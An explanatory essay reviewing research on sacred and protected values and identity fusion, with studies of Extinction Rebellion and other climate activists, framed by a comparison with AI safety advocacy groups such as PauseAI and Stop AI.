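# Sacred values and identity in climate activism, and what they suggest about AI safety advocacy

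## What do sacred values and identity fusion mean, and why compare climate activism with AI safety?

In psychology, a sacred value is a commitment that people refuse to trade for money or any other ordinary good. Identity fusion is a bond with a group or cause so close that a person feels at one with it. Psychologists developed the two ideas separately, sacred values partly through surveys in which people would not put a price on nature, and identity fusion after the terrorist attacks in New York in 2001 and Madrid in 2004. Both ideas are relevant to climate activism, where some campaigners refuse to consider certain technologies or bargains and some have made the movement a large part of who they are.

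In a pollution credit scheme, a government caps the total that factories may emit, issues permits up to the cap and lets firms trade them. Suppose everyone agrees that the cap would cut a region's emissions from 100,000 tonnes a year to 70,000. An environmentalist may still reject the scheme because they believe no company should be able to pay for the right to pollute. In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues use a refusal of this kind to illustrate moral decisions that seem not to respond to costs and benefits. They also find it puzzling, since the people most offended by pollution presumably care most about how much of it there is.

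### Protected values and sacred values

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines a protected value as one that resists trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. It proposes that such a value works as an absolute rule about actions (do not fell ancient forest) rather than the goal about outcomes an economist would expect (keep as much ancient forest standing as possible). Someone who holds the rule will therefore refuse to fell a little forest to prevent much more felling, even though doing so would serve the goal.

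Several habits of judgement should follow from such a rule. Consequence insensitivity means holding to the judgement whatever the act's consequences. Quantity insensitivity means judging a small violation as bad as a large one, so that clearing one acre is as wrong as clearing five. Omission bias means judging harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. In the standard example, some people would leave a dam shut even though opening it would save twenty species of fish downstream and wipe out only two. Baron and Spranca also expected the rule to govern a person's own acts without requiring her to reduce the number of such acts in the world. By the same reasoning as the refusal of pollution credits, opponents of abortion might oppose public money for family-planning programmes that carry out abortions, even if the spending lowered the total. In five studies,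 each predicted trait was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

Researchers usually test for a protected value with a single question. Baron and his colleagues describe an act and offer three answers: no objection, acceptable if the benefits are great enough, and unacceptable however great the benefits. They count anyone who picks the third as holding a protected value on that issue.

"However great" cannot quite mean infinite worth, because a person who gave one thing infinite worth would spend all her time and money on it, and nobody does. Iliev and colleagues give the example of a devoted parent who still does not break into a closed drugstore to get a thermometer. Prohibitions are easier to live by, because a person can usually obey any number of them at once by doing nothing. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* points out that some protected values require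 action, and a campaigner who feels bound to do something about the climate may well hold one of those.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, with Kristel and colleagues (2000), defines a value as sacred when a moral community treats it as so far above ordinary goods that even comparing them is out of place. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred thing against an ordinary one, such as nature against money. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, gave the example of asking people how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth, which people find offensive as well as hard to answer. On this view, making the comparison is itself offensive, because someone who works out the cash value of a friendship shows that he is not much of a friend.

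Tetlock's group expected two reactions, moral outrage and moral cleansing. Moral outrage combines a harsh view of the proposer's character, anger, and a wish to punish both the proposer and anyone who lets the proposal pass. In moral cleansing, people who have merely thought about the trade feel tainted and do something to reaffirm the value.

In one experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.41 when he chose the hospital's other needs and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. Even when he saved Johnny, outrage was higher if he had first thought long and hard about it (3.43) than if he had decided at once (1.51). Other participants read a version in which Robert had one liver and two dying boys, a tragic trade-off between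 two sacred things. In that version, long deliberation made people think better of him. Readers of the money version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.88 against 4.06). This fits moral cleansing, but Tetlock and colleagues concede that the story may simply have reminded people that hospitals need organs.

Political camps differ in what they hold sacred. In a companion experiment, the same team recruited 127 students from campus political organisations, from libertarians to Marxists, and asked them about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded. The participants were politically active, which is unusual in this literature, but the trades they judged did not involve the environment.

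The two accounts predict different reactions from the environmentalist to the pollution credits. If Baron and Spranca are right, the size of the cut should matter little to her, because she objects to the act of licensing pollution. If Tetlock is right, she should also be angry with the economist who proposed the scheme, think less of a colleague who took a week to consider it, and perhaps renew her membership of an environmental group. His account also allows for her to accept the credits. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic, and a regulator could present the credits as a choice between her principle and the health of children who live near the factories. Unlike a protected value, which can be one person's private rule, a sacred value needs a community that shares it.

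Moral conviction is a broader term than either. It is the sense that an attitude is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. People who feel it tend to think their view holds for everyone, and they feel pressure to act on it. They may still bargain, as when a campaigner who is morally certain that governments must cut emissions spends her career negotiating how fast.

### Identity fusion and the devoted actor

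An undergraduate and a Greenpeace activist may both say that no benefit could justify destroying ancient forest. Iliev and colleagues still expect them to behave very differently, and suggest that a catalyst, such as a triggering event or a close circle of like-minded friends, turns the stated value into action. Identity fusion is one possible explanation of what changes in the person.

Attachment to a group is usually measured as identification, a feeling of allegiance to the group. In classic social identity theory, which underlies that measure, the more someone thinks as a group member, for example as a Spaniard, the less they think as an individual. Swann, Klein and Gómez (2024), in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, argue that this doesn't hold for strongly fused people, who keep a strong personal self and devote its energy to the group. The fusion questionnaire therefore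 includes items on strength in both directions ("I make my group strong", "I am strong because of my group") as well as on oneness with the group.

In one set of experiments, researchers tested the idea by giving participants unexpectedly favourable feedback about their personal qualities, which clashed with how they saw themselves. Strongly fused participants then became more willing to endorse fighting and dying for their group, while weakly fused participants did not. This suggests that the personal self remains active in strongly fused people, since otherwise a challenge to it would not be expected to affect their loyalty to the group.

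Researchers still disagree about how far fusion differs from identification. Swann and colleagues cite correlations of 0.23 to 0.56 between the fusion questionnaire and three identification scales, and the highest of these is a considerable overlap. Siromahov and Hata (2023), in *Rethinking Identity Fusion*, complain that new research increasingly fails to separate the two. Researchers have also extended the theory beyond groups to values, ideologies and individual people. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* mentions humanity and climate action among the newer subjects. This matters for climate activists, who may feel at one with the cause, or with humanity, and care little for any particular organisation.

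The anthropologist Scott Atran joined the two lines of research in the devoted-actor hypothesis, which he sets out in *The Devoted Actor* (2016). According to this hypothesis, people become willing to make costly sacrifices for a sacred value, and at the extreme to kill and die for it, particularly when the value has become part of a group identity with which they are fused. A devoted actor considers what duty requires and gives little thought to the likely risks and rewards. Atran thinks this helps weak groups hold out against richer opponents who depend on pay and promotion.

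The evidence comes mostly from violent conflict. *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* draws on interviews with 260 Moroccans from neighbourhoods with past links to militant jihad and an online experiment with 644 Spaniards. Both studies supported the hypothesis, but they recorded willingness to make sacrifices rather than actual sacrifices, which are harder to make. In the research that Swann and colleagues review, fusion predicts violent action for a group better than sacred values or moral convictions do, so it is unclear how much sacred values contribute.

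A study of 650 Israeli settlers in the West Bank comes closer to ordinary activism. The researchers asked how the settlers would resist the removal of their settlements. Willingness to use violence depended only on whether the settlers thought it morally right, but Atran (2017) reports that standard models of rational choice predicted their decisions about picketing and blocking streets. Climate protest consists largely of nonviolent tactics like these, so people who sit down in a road may still be considering whether it works.

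### Three reasons for the same refusal

Three people might oppose a new nuclear power station for different reasons. The first would oppose it even if it were cheap, safe and certain to replace coal, because she thinks leaving radioactive waste to later generations is wrong in itself. The second has nothing against nuclear power but believes the station will cost more and start operating later than wind farms with the same output. The third cannot judge the engineering and does not believe the figures because they come from the company that wants to build the station. All three may carry the same placard, and a survey that measures only support for the station would not distinguish them.

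The three people differ in what could change their minds. Better cost figures are irrelevant to the first, who holds an absolute value. Hers is the only one of the three positions that is a protected value in Baron and Spranca's sense. Better figures might persuade the second person, but they will not persuade the third unless they come from someone he trusts.

Tetlock tried to separate values from beliefs by asking people about markets in human organs. According to the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, the question was whether taboos are pure feeling or rest on beliefs about cause and effect. In a study that Iliev and colleagues describe, participants firmly opposed such markets. The experimenter then told them that sales would take place only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get help to pay for transplants, and that nobody would have to sell an organ out of need.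 This changed the minds of 40% of those who had held a sacred value against the trade, so their opposition had apparently rested, at least in part, on expectations about who would suffer. The responses of the other 60% are harder to interpret, because some presumably held the value absolutely, while others may have doubted that any real market would keep those promises.

Experiments can stipulate the facts, but outside the laboratory the environmentalist at the dam would reasonably want to know what else happens when it opens. The three reasons are also hard to separate within one person. Baron and Spranca predicted that people with protected values would wishfully deny that any trade-off was needed. Someone who sincerely believes that renewables can do everything more cheaply may believe it because they had already rejected nuclear power, or because they read the cost estimates.

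The same caution applies to geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, chiefly by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide. Some opponents regard it as a trespass on nature. Others fear mitigation deterrence, in which the promise of a technical remedy weakens efforts to cut emissions. Evidence could support or undermine that forecast. Rejecting nuclear power or geoengineering does not by itself show a closed mind. To show that, a researcher would have to see how a person responds when the facts change and she learns of it from a source she trusts.

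### The climate groups and AI risk advocacy

Greenpeace, an international environmental organisation that began in Canada in 1971, combines lobbying with direct action at sea and on industrial sites. Extinction Rebellion started in Britain in 2018 and uses mass civil disobedience to press governments for faster cuts in emissions. Fridays for Future grew out of the school strike that Greta Thunberg began outside the Swedish parliament the same year.

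AI risk advocacy, public or political work to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI, covers at least as wide a range. Staff at AI laboratories who argue for caution from inside are at one end, along with policy researchers who draft rules and brief legislators. PauseAI is a protest and lobbying group that wants an international halt to developing the most powerful systems. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that would match or surpass human abilities, and has turned to civil disobedience.

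People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious damage, look to the climate movement because the two problems are similar. Each movement warns of a global danger that no country can remove alone. Part of the harm lies in the future, and most people must rely on experts to judge it. The remedies impose costs now, on industries with money to resist them. Climate campaigners have worked on their problem for decades longer, so their choices have left a record. The kind of commitment Atran studies could help with such a danger, since he finds that people give unusual weight to distant places and far-off events when a sacred value is at stake. It could also make a movement slow to accept a useful remedy.

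AI is a young political issue, but sacred values can form around young issues. Atran describes experiments in which 11 to 13% of Iranian participants treated their country's nuclear energy programme as sacred, although it had little history. The programme had become tied to national identity and religion, and offering this minority economic rewards to give it up made them angrier and more attached to it.

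## How absolute are environmental values when they are tested?

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes an interview study and six further experiments that test whether people who give an absolute answer keep to it under questioning. In the interviews, Leshner read fifty students a list of thirteen acts and asked whether each could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Cutting down every tree in an old-growth forest was never acceptable to 58% of them, compared with 36% for a dam that threatened many fish with extinction and 90% for a company dumping its trash in a local river. Leshner then asked the students to reconsider.

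The usual survey question can't identify committed environmentalists if nine students in ten reject dumping in the river at any price. Some of them may just be saying firmly that dumping is bad. So researchers have also studied which other judgements go with an absolute answer, and whether people still give that answer when asked differently.

### What goes with an absolute answer

One question from Baron and Spranca tests whether a protected value works as a rule about one's own actions. Respondents imagine they can buy the last share on special offer in a company that does something they object to, such as destroying forests. If they don't buy it, someone else will, and their decision doesn't affect the price, so buying the share makes no difference to the forests. People with a protected value for forests still tended to call the purchase wrong, which makes sense if they wanted no part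 in the destruction.

In another of their experiments, participants said how much they would pay to save endangered species at different chances of success. People with a protected value for species adjusted the amount to the odds less than others did, but they still adjusted it somewhat. This was an early sign that these values are less than absolute in practice.

Lim and Baron looked for the same traits outside the United States. In 1996 they gave a questionnaire about twenty values to 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in Pennsylvania. In all three countries, people with protected values were more likely to judge small and large violations alike, to deny that any trade-off was needed and to get angry about violations. Neither posturing nor simple strength of feeling seemed to explain the pattern. The countries differed in which values people protected, but not in the ways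 Lim and Baron had predicted.

*Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports three experiments linking protected values to omission bias, the bias against harmful acts. In the dam question, participants say whether they would open the dam, then give the largest number of downstream species they would accept losing to save the twenty species. Their score is that number divided by twenty. Someone who cared only about how many species survive would accept up to nineteen losses and score 0.95, while someone who refused to cause any extinction would score 0.

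People with protected values gave only modestly lower numbers. When Baron and Leshner repeated the exercise with 63 people and eight dilemmas, the average correlation between holding a protected value and the score was −0.18, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect negative one. Comparing people by how many protected values they held overall gave a correlation of −0.35. Correlations of this size imply that many people who call extinction unacceptable whatever the benefit would still open the dam.

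Ritov and Baron found only a weak tendency for people with protected values to disregard the number of harmful acts. In one experiment, some participants were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain. This leaves room for persuasion, because the same mine can be described as creating 500 jobs or as saving a town from losing them. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009) later confirmed that protected values correlate with omission bias. It also found that changing people's apparent emotional responses changed neither their protected values nor their omission bias, so emotion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

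### Duties to act

The dam question is skewed towards finding a bias against acting. A participant can show that bias by naming a low number, but to show the opposite bias she would have to accept losing more than twenty species to save twenty, which is absurd. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, therefore wrote choices in which neither option had the better average outcome and gave them to 78 undergraduates at Northwestern University.

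In one scenario, the participant runs a plant that emits 120 tons of carbon dioxide a year. If she installs filters, 80 tons will still escape. If she does nothing, the town will plant trees, with a one-third chance of absorbing all 120 tons and a two-thirds chance of absorbing none. Both options leave 80 tons in the air on average. Among students with a protected value on the issue, 62% installed the filters, compared with 34% of the others. The pattern was similar for toxic waste and contaminated drinking water but nearly absent for genetically engineered crops. Across all four scenarios, students with three or four protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for those with none or one.

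Tanner and Medin had changed the measure of protected values, which may explain why this result looks like the reverse of omission bias. In the earlier studies, holding a protected value meant calling a harmful act unacceptable however great the benefits. Here it meant agreeing that people should do something helpful, such as installing the filters, "no matter how small the benefits". Anyone who agrees with that can be expected to install them. The experiment shows that people hold absolute duties as well as absolute prohibitions, but not that people with absolute prohibitions are keen to act. The same person can easily hold both, for instance a ban on felling ancient forest and a duty to cut emissions, and the two may conflict.

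An unpublished study that Tanner and Medin mention is more relevant to the earlier results because it used the original type of question. It again found more omission bias among people with protected values, but those people seldom said they refused because the act was morally forbidden. In one question, a logging company would take 100 square miles of a national park and leave 1,000 square miles of similar forest alone. Many who declined this trade said that the park might have historical or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to defend parks from loggers. The first reason is about what would be lost, and people might drop it if they learned that the park was ordinary woodland.

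The students with many protected values were also less swayed by wording. The researchers described the same outcomes either as lives saved or emissions avoided, or as the matching losses. When the outcome of acting was certain, students with few protected values chose to act 69% of the time under the positive wording and 31% under the negative. For students with many, the figures were 80% and 69%, and the wording made no reliable difference to their choices. Here people with absolute values avoided a well-known error of judgement, but the evidence is thin. Only 21 students had few protected values, and they were spread over four versions of the questionnaire, about five to each.

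Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, kept the original measure of protected values but changed how they asked about the trade-off. Half of their 74 undergraduates answered the usual dam question and similar ones about famine relief and forests. The other half went through a list, saying whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species downstream. In the first group, people with more protected values would accept less harm to prevent greater harm (a correlation of −0.57), but in the second group they would accept more (0.38).

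Bartels and Medin suggest that the usual question draws attention to whether one should cause any harm at all, while the list implies that some trade is acceptable and draws attention to getting a good one. They compare this to someone who would hate to sell a family heirloom but, having decided to sell, insists on the best price out of respect for it. The second result can also be read less favorably. Each person's score was the highest loss at which they would still open the dam, and a footnote credits Baron with the point that the highest and lowest scores may simply reflect a fixed preference for acting or not acting. A student who felt bound to rescue the twenty species and said yes five times would get the top score for sensitivity to numbers without having considered them.

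On either reading, the form of the question affects how absolute people appear. Bartels (2008) reports a similar effect in decisions to harm. When participants judged a decision by itself, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged two decisions side by side, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether someone did the harm or allowed it. A survey that asks only about nuclear power is therefore likely to find more absolute opposition than one that asks people to compare it with coal.

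### Asking people for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute answers were hasty generalisations. A person may agree that no benefit is worth the loss of a pristine rainforest without having considered benefits such as a cure for malaria. In the interviews, Leshner asked the fifty students to revisit each refusal and try to think of a benefit that would make the act acceptable. They succeeded for about half of the refusals, including 69% of those to cut the forest and 72% of those to build the dam. But they withdrew only about a quarter of the refusals for which they had thought of an exception, or roughly one in ten of all refusals.

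The clearest result comes from the experiment with 63 people, because it had a comparison group. Participants answered questions about eight values, tried to think of exceptions to all, half or none of them, and then answered again. Among those who looked for exceptions to half the values, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for that half and barely changed for the other half (46% before, 47% after). They evidently did not look for exceptions to the other values unprompted.

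Of 51 absolute answers that the researchers challenged in this way, 17 changed. In 18 cases the person could think of no exception, and in the remaining 16 the person named one but kept the absolute answer. Most of the exceptions traded off goods of the same kind, such as letting one species die to save several. Someone who makes that exception has given up a strict ban on causing extinctions but may still consider it taboo to trade a species for any amount of money.

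People may also tick "never" because no other answer on the questionnaire is closer to their view. Baron and Leshner gave fifty people a longer list of answers, including "unacceptable as a general rule", with exceptions where one is sure enough, and that sufficient benefits can be imagined but do not occur in the real world. In 38% of cases, people still said they could imagine no situation in which the act would be acceptable.

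Protected values can also conflict with each other. Another 52 people imagined being president of the United States and having to choose between cuts to programmes such as protecting endangered species, famine relief and enforcing the laws against clear-cutting. When both programmes involved protected values, participants usually thought it would not be immoral to sacrifice one to spare the other. They also said that such choices can always be avoided in 23% of these cases, compared with 12% of ordinary conflicts, which fits Baron and Spranca's prediction that people deny the need for a trade-off. They may sometimes have been right, since a president can often find the money elsewhere.

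### Why infinite value does not work

Taken literally, an absolute answer could mean that the forest has infinite value. Economists who survey the public have a practical reason to avoid this reading, because if they average what people would pay to save a forest, a single infinite answer makes the average infinite. Satterfield recounts that critics of such surveys point to the many respondents who protest by answering zero or who name an impossible sum. Some of these people may hold protected values, and others may only be showing how strongly they feel.

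Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010), in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, argue that treating the environment as infinitely valuable would also be bad for conservation. The standard way to rank options with uncertain results is by expected value: you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of saving a mangrove forest and another has a 1% chance. If the forest is worth 100 units, the plans have expected values of 90 and 1, so the first is clearly better. If the forest is infinitely valuable, the plans tie, because infinity multiplied by 0.9 or 0.01 is still infinity.

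The same happens with losses. Every option leaves some chance that the forest will burn or fall to disease, and even the smallest chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. Adding the price of a fire service or the value of a hospital changes nothing, because infinity plus or minus a finite amount is still infinity. Doing nothing therefore has the same expected loss as the best possible protection. On the usual mathematics, a large infinitely valuable forest is also worth no more than a small one, so someone who gave nature infinite value in order to protect it would have no reason to prefer the bigger reserve.

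Colyvan and colleagues consider a less extreme version, which ranks values the way a dictionary orders words. Environmental gains come first, and money matters only when two options are equally good for the environment. This restores some sensible comparisons, such as ranking saving two species above saving one. But it still causes problems when outcomes are uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion improvement in a species' chances would outrank any guaranteed economic benefit, even one that fed a great many people. Newer forms of decision theory can rank some infinite prospects, but Colyvan and colleagues think these theories need more work before they can avoid the problems entirely.

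They sympathise with the wish to correct analyses that undervalue nature. They propose measuring its value more fully while still treating it as finite.

An environmentalist could reply that she has a rule against destroying ancient forest and never meant that its value is infinite. This avoids the arithmetic, but she still has to decide how likely the harm must be before an act breaks the rule. If any chance counts, she can't drive past the forest, because a spark from her exhaust could set it alight. If only certain destruction counts, the rule permits a series of risky policies that together will probably destroy forests. Baron and Leshner make the same point about species, where a government that repeatedly makes decisions with a 10% risk of causing an extinction will cause one about a tenth of the time. After twenty such decisions, the chance of at least one extinction is about 88%.

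### Telling an absolute value from a very large one

Suppose that Ruth values a 1,000-hectare forest at $10 billion, or $10 million a hectare, while Daniel would not trade any of it for anything. A mining company wants to clear the whole forest and offers the region benefits worth $500 million. Daniel refuses, as he would refuse any offer, and Ruth refuses because the loss would be twenty times the gain. The company raises its offer to $2 billion, and both still refuse. Few real projects would offer as much as $10 billion, so raising the offer may never reveal that Ruth would accept a large enough one.

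Reducing the harm does reveal it. The table keeps the benefit at $500 million and changes what happens to the forest.

| Proposal | Ruth's expected loss | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all 1,000 hectares | $10 billion | Refuses | Refuses |
| Clear 100 hectares | $1 billion | Refuses | Refuses |
| Clear 10 hectares | $100 million | Accepts | Refuses |
| Run a 1-in-10 risk of losing the whole forest | $1 billion | Refuses | Refuses |
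| Run a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing the whole forest | $10 million | Accepts | Refuses |

Ruth changes her answer at 50 hectares, or at a 5% risk of losing everything, because her expected loss at either point is exactly $500 million. An observer who found that point could calculate that she values the forest at $10 billion. If she disliked gambling with forests, or thought the first few hectares especially valuable, her answer would change at a different point, but it would still change, unlike Daniel's.

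A third neighbour might hold an absolute rule but treat a one-in-ten-million risk as no risk at all, as most people do when they cross the road. If the observer varied only the probability of harm, this neighbour would accept the smallest risks and be mistaken for someone like Ruth, even though she would still refuse any action that was certain to clear even one hectare. The observer therefore has to reduce the size of the harm as well as its likelihood.

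A researcher can test whether a value is absolute by holding the benefit fixed, making the harm smaller and then less probable, and seeing whether the person still refuses. If the person starts to accept the harm, and accepts more than just tiny risks, the value is finite, though possibly enormous. If the person refuses even the smallest certain harm, the value is absolute for practical purposes. A campaign's record can provide the same test if a technology became much safer or a project much smaller and the campaigners had to respond.

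As with the nuclear power station, a refusal counts in this test only if the person believes the figures. Daniel might turn down the ten hectares because he expects the company to come back for the rest. Campaign statements need particular care because groups have tactical reasons to sound absolute. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often claim protected values they do not hold.

### What happened when researchers reduced the harm

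Two of Baron and Leshner's experiments come close to this test. In one, 49 people played a government regulator deciding whether to approve a new genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from one stomach ache per million people who ate it to the extinction of several wild plants and the animals that feed on them. The benefits ranged from cheaper wheat in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Participants rated each pairing of harm and benefit at sixteen combinations of probability, then said whether a low enough probability of that kind of harm was acceptable or whether there had to be no harm at all.

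Many of those who demanded no harm at all still accepted some risk of it. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved the wheat in 43% of cases, compared with about 8% when the chance was 1 in 10. Approval also fell as the risk rose among people without a protected value on the question, from 86% to 34%. People claimed an absolute objection less often when the wheat would benefit malnourished children (19% of cases) than when it would benefit American farmers and shoppers (30%).

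The other experiment presented 52 people with ten harms, including the extinction of an animal species and the clear-cutting of a square mile of old-growth forest. It varied the probability of each harm and the number of occurrences, from 1 to 125. People with protected values accepted a 1-in-10-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. The number of occurrences also affected their answers about as much as it did for values they did not protect. If they had held absolute rules and treated tiny risks as zero, the number should have mattered little.

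Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", which fits about half of what they found. In the wheat experiment, more than half of the absolute refusals held even at odds of 10 million to 1 with a certain benefit. The design probably also made people look more flexible than they were. The software did not let participants rate a worse case above a better one, so any variation had to run in the expected direction. Seeing sixteen graded rows on one page probably also encouraged participants to give graded answers, much as Bartels and Medin's list did. The largest risk in either experiment was 1 in 10, so nobody was offered a trade with a small but certain harm, which would best distinguish Ruth from Daniel.

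The order of the questions also mattered. In the experiment with ten harms, people accepted violations 36% of the time if they rated the risks before stating their values, but only 18% of the time if they stated their values first. Baron and Leshner find this hard to interpret but suggest that the second group was trying to be consistent with the values they had just stated. This may matter for activists, who have usually declared their position, often in public, long before anyone offers them a compromise.

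### From students to activists

Most of these participants were undergraduates. The rest were mainly volunteers who filled in web questionnaires for $3 to $5, some of whom had arrived from a page advertising free things. None of these researchers set out to recruit people who campaign on the environment, though Tanner and Medin asked students to imagine being an environmental activist with influence over a hospital. The researchers also did not observe what anyone did outside the questionnaire. Baron and Leshner state that their results do not show how people actually behave, since someone may sincerely believe that species are beyond price and still buy products that help to destroy them.

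Activists might be harder to move than the students were, or easier. If absolute answers soften because people have never considered an exception, campaigners may hold to theirs more firmly, since they have heard the exceptions many times and prepared replies. They also have friends and colleagues who would notice if they changed their minds, whereas a student fills in a questionnaire alone. But someone who has spent years on forest policy has probably had to choose which forest to defend with a limited budget, and so has already practised the kind of trade-off that the students were facing for the first time.

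## How strongly do climate activists identify with their movement?

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed Extinction Rebellion members about their attachment to the movement, but they have measured identification and moral conviction rather than fusion. Most fusion research is about people's bonds with their country. This section starts with that research because it suggests what fusion would predict if climate activists turned out to be fused.

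### Measuring fusion

The simplest measure is a set of five pictures. Each shows one circle for the self and another for the group, ranging from two separate circles to one inside the other. People pick the picture that best describes their relationship with the group. *Why care for humanity?* (Reinhardt and Whitehouse, 2024) scored the answers from 1 (least overlap) to 5 (most). In a newer version, the dynamic index, people move the circle on a screen. There is also a verbal scale, a questionnaire on oneness and mutual strength. *What Sustains Wars* explains that the second circle can also stand for a value, so a researcher could label it "the climate cause".

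*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants to measure how closely fusion is associated with extreme attitudes and intentions on a group's behalf, such as willingness to die for it or to join violent protests. The average correlation was 0.50. At that level, about two-thirds of the more fused half of people would also be in the more extreme half, compared with half of them if the two were unrelated.

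The average for ordinary identification was 0.37. In the 30 studies that measured both, fusion again did better, by 0.48 to 0.37, but across the whole collection its advantage appeared only in published studies. The verbal fusion scale also did no better than the identification scale researchers most often compare it with, which includes the item "This [group]'s successes are my successes". Varmann and colleagues accept that this identification scale may come close to measuring fusion, or that fusion may just be strong identification.

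The average correlation was 0.52 for the verbal scale, 0.41 for the pictures and 0.33 for the dynamic index, although the last figure comes from only four studies. Of the 106 results, 85 came from Spain and the United States, where the averages were similar. The only British study found a correlation of 0.17. One study is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution because much of the research on Extinction Rebellion is British.

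Fusion with a group a person does not belong to was more strongly linked to extreme orientations (0.62) than fusion with one's own country was (0.48). Some foreign fighters, for instance, felt more at one with the Kurds than with their own ethnic group. Climate activists may be similar, as many say they are acting for people in poorer countries or for later generations. The link was also stronger for extreme collective action, such as violent protest (an average of 0.61 across seven studies), than for willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices (0.49).

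Most of these studies asked people only once what they would be willing to do, so they can't show whether fusion makes people more extreme or whether something else, such as a threat to the group, causes both. Varmann and colleagues think this probably inflated their average. They left out studies of fusion with values and animals, so their figures apply only to bonds with other people.

### Surveys of Extinction Rebellion

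Furlong and Vignoles (2021), in *Social identification in collective climate activism*, surveyed 203 people who were active in Extinction Rebellion or might become active. They measured moral conviction and identification, not fusion. Their results were consistent with two paths into action. In the first, people with strong moral convictions about climate change become angry, identify with Extinction Rebellion and take part in its protests. In the second, people who identify with others all over the world and believe that their own contribution matters come to identify with Extinction Rebellion and then act.

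Identification is the last step before action on both paths, but a survey of this kind can't confirm the order. Someone might go on a march because a friend invited her, enjoy the company and only later become angry about climate policy. Furlong and Vignoles call for experiments and for studies that follow people over time. They also found that confidence in the group's ability to succeed predicted what people intended to do but not what they had done, while fear, guilt and hope predicted neither.

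Few other researchers have surveyed activists on these questions. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* counts only three studies of radical action among climate activists, including its own. One of the other two recruited 223 Germans, partly through activist social media, and the other recruited 253 German psychology students.

Vignoles, quoted by Varmann and colleagues, had earlier argued that a feeling of oneness with the group is already central to identification. If that is right, the survey measured much the same bond that fusion researchers study. But fusion may be distinct from identification, in which case nobody knows how many of the 203 respondents were fused with the movement.

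Identification played a smaller role in a much larger survey. For *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) invited 160,103 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list and obtained usable answers from 1,375 (under 1%). Some subscribers may do little more than read the emails, but 13% of respondents reported having been arrested and 34% reported surveillance. The respondents' median age was 63, while participants in the fusion studies averaged about 33. In those studies, the link between fusion and extreme orientations was weaker in older samples.

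The researchers asked about lawful action, such as signing petitions and joining approved marches, and rule-breaking action, such as blocking roads. They also measured how strongly people identified with the environmental movement as a whole. They compared predictors using standardised coefficients, which put the strength of each on a common scale where 0 means no relation. After they controlled for past participation, emotions and other factors, the coefficient for identification was 0.06 for lawful action. It was 0.03 for rule-breaking action, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

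Identity may still matter to these people. Most subscribers probably identify with the movement to some degree, which leaves less variation for a survey to detect. Identification may also have led them to take part in the past, and the analysis controlled for past participation. Identification had a small link with rule-breaking (0.09) before the researchers added repression and emotions to the analysis.

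Experience of repression, such as arrest or a fine, was the best predictor of willingness to break rules (0.30). Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues think this suggests that repression mostly motivates committed activists, partly by reducing their fear. But police arrest people who block roads, so those who had experienced the most repression may already have been more willing to break rules. The researchers controlled for how often people had attended events, but this may not distinguish those who marched from those who glued themselves to something.

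Expecting repression had no direct link to either kind of action. People who expected it were angrier and more contemptuous, which was associated with greater willingness to break rules, but they were also more afraid, which was associated with less willingness.

Belief that the movement could achieve its political aims did not predict either kind of action, which fits the idea that devoted actors disregard their odds of success. But these people did care about some results. Those who thought their own participation made a difference were more willing to break rules (0.10), and those who thought protest strengthened the movement were more willing to take lawful action (0.11). An activist may expect no government action this year and still care whether a protest brings in new members.

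### Scientists who become activists

More than a thousand people accepted arrest during Extinction Rebellion's London protests of April 2019. For his doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, *Scientists as Activists*, Finnerty (2024) planned to test whether fusion with humanity could explain such sacrifices. He dropped the idea before collecting data, partly because Extinction Rebellion is concerned with animals and the rest of nature as well as people.

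Finnerty instead measured how widely people extend their moral concern and their sense of self. Those who extended them more widely identified more with environmental activists and did more activism. But this breadth is different from fusion, which concerns the depth of a single attachment. Someone could feel some connection with whales, forests and strangers abroad without being fused with any of them.

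He also surveyed 329 scientists in 41 countries. Their beliefs about what being a scientist involves predicted their activism better than how strongly they identified as scientists. Scientists were more active if they saw protecting the environment as part of their duty and believed that activism would not compromise their objectivity. Two people can therefore identify equally strongly as scientists, yet one may conclude that scientists should speak out and the other that they should stay neutral.

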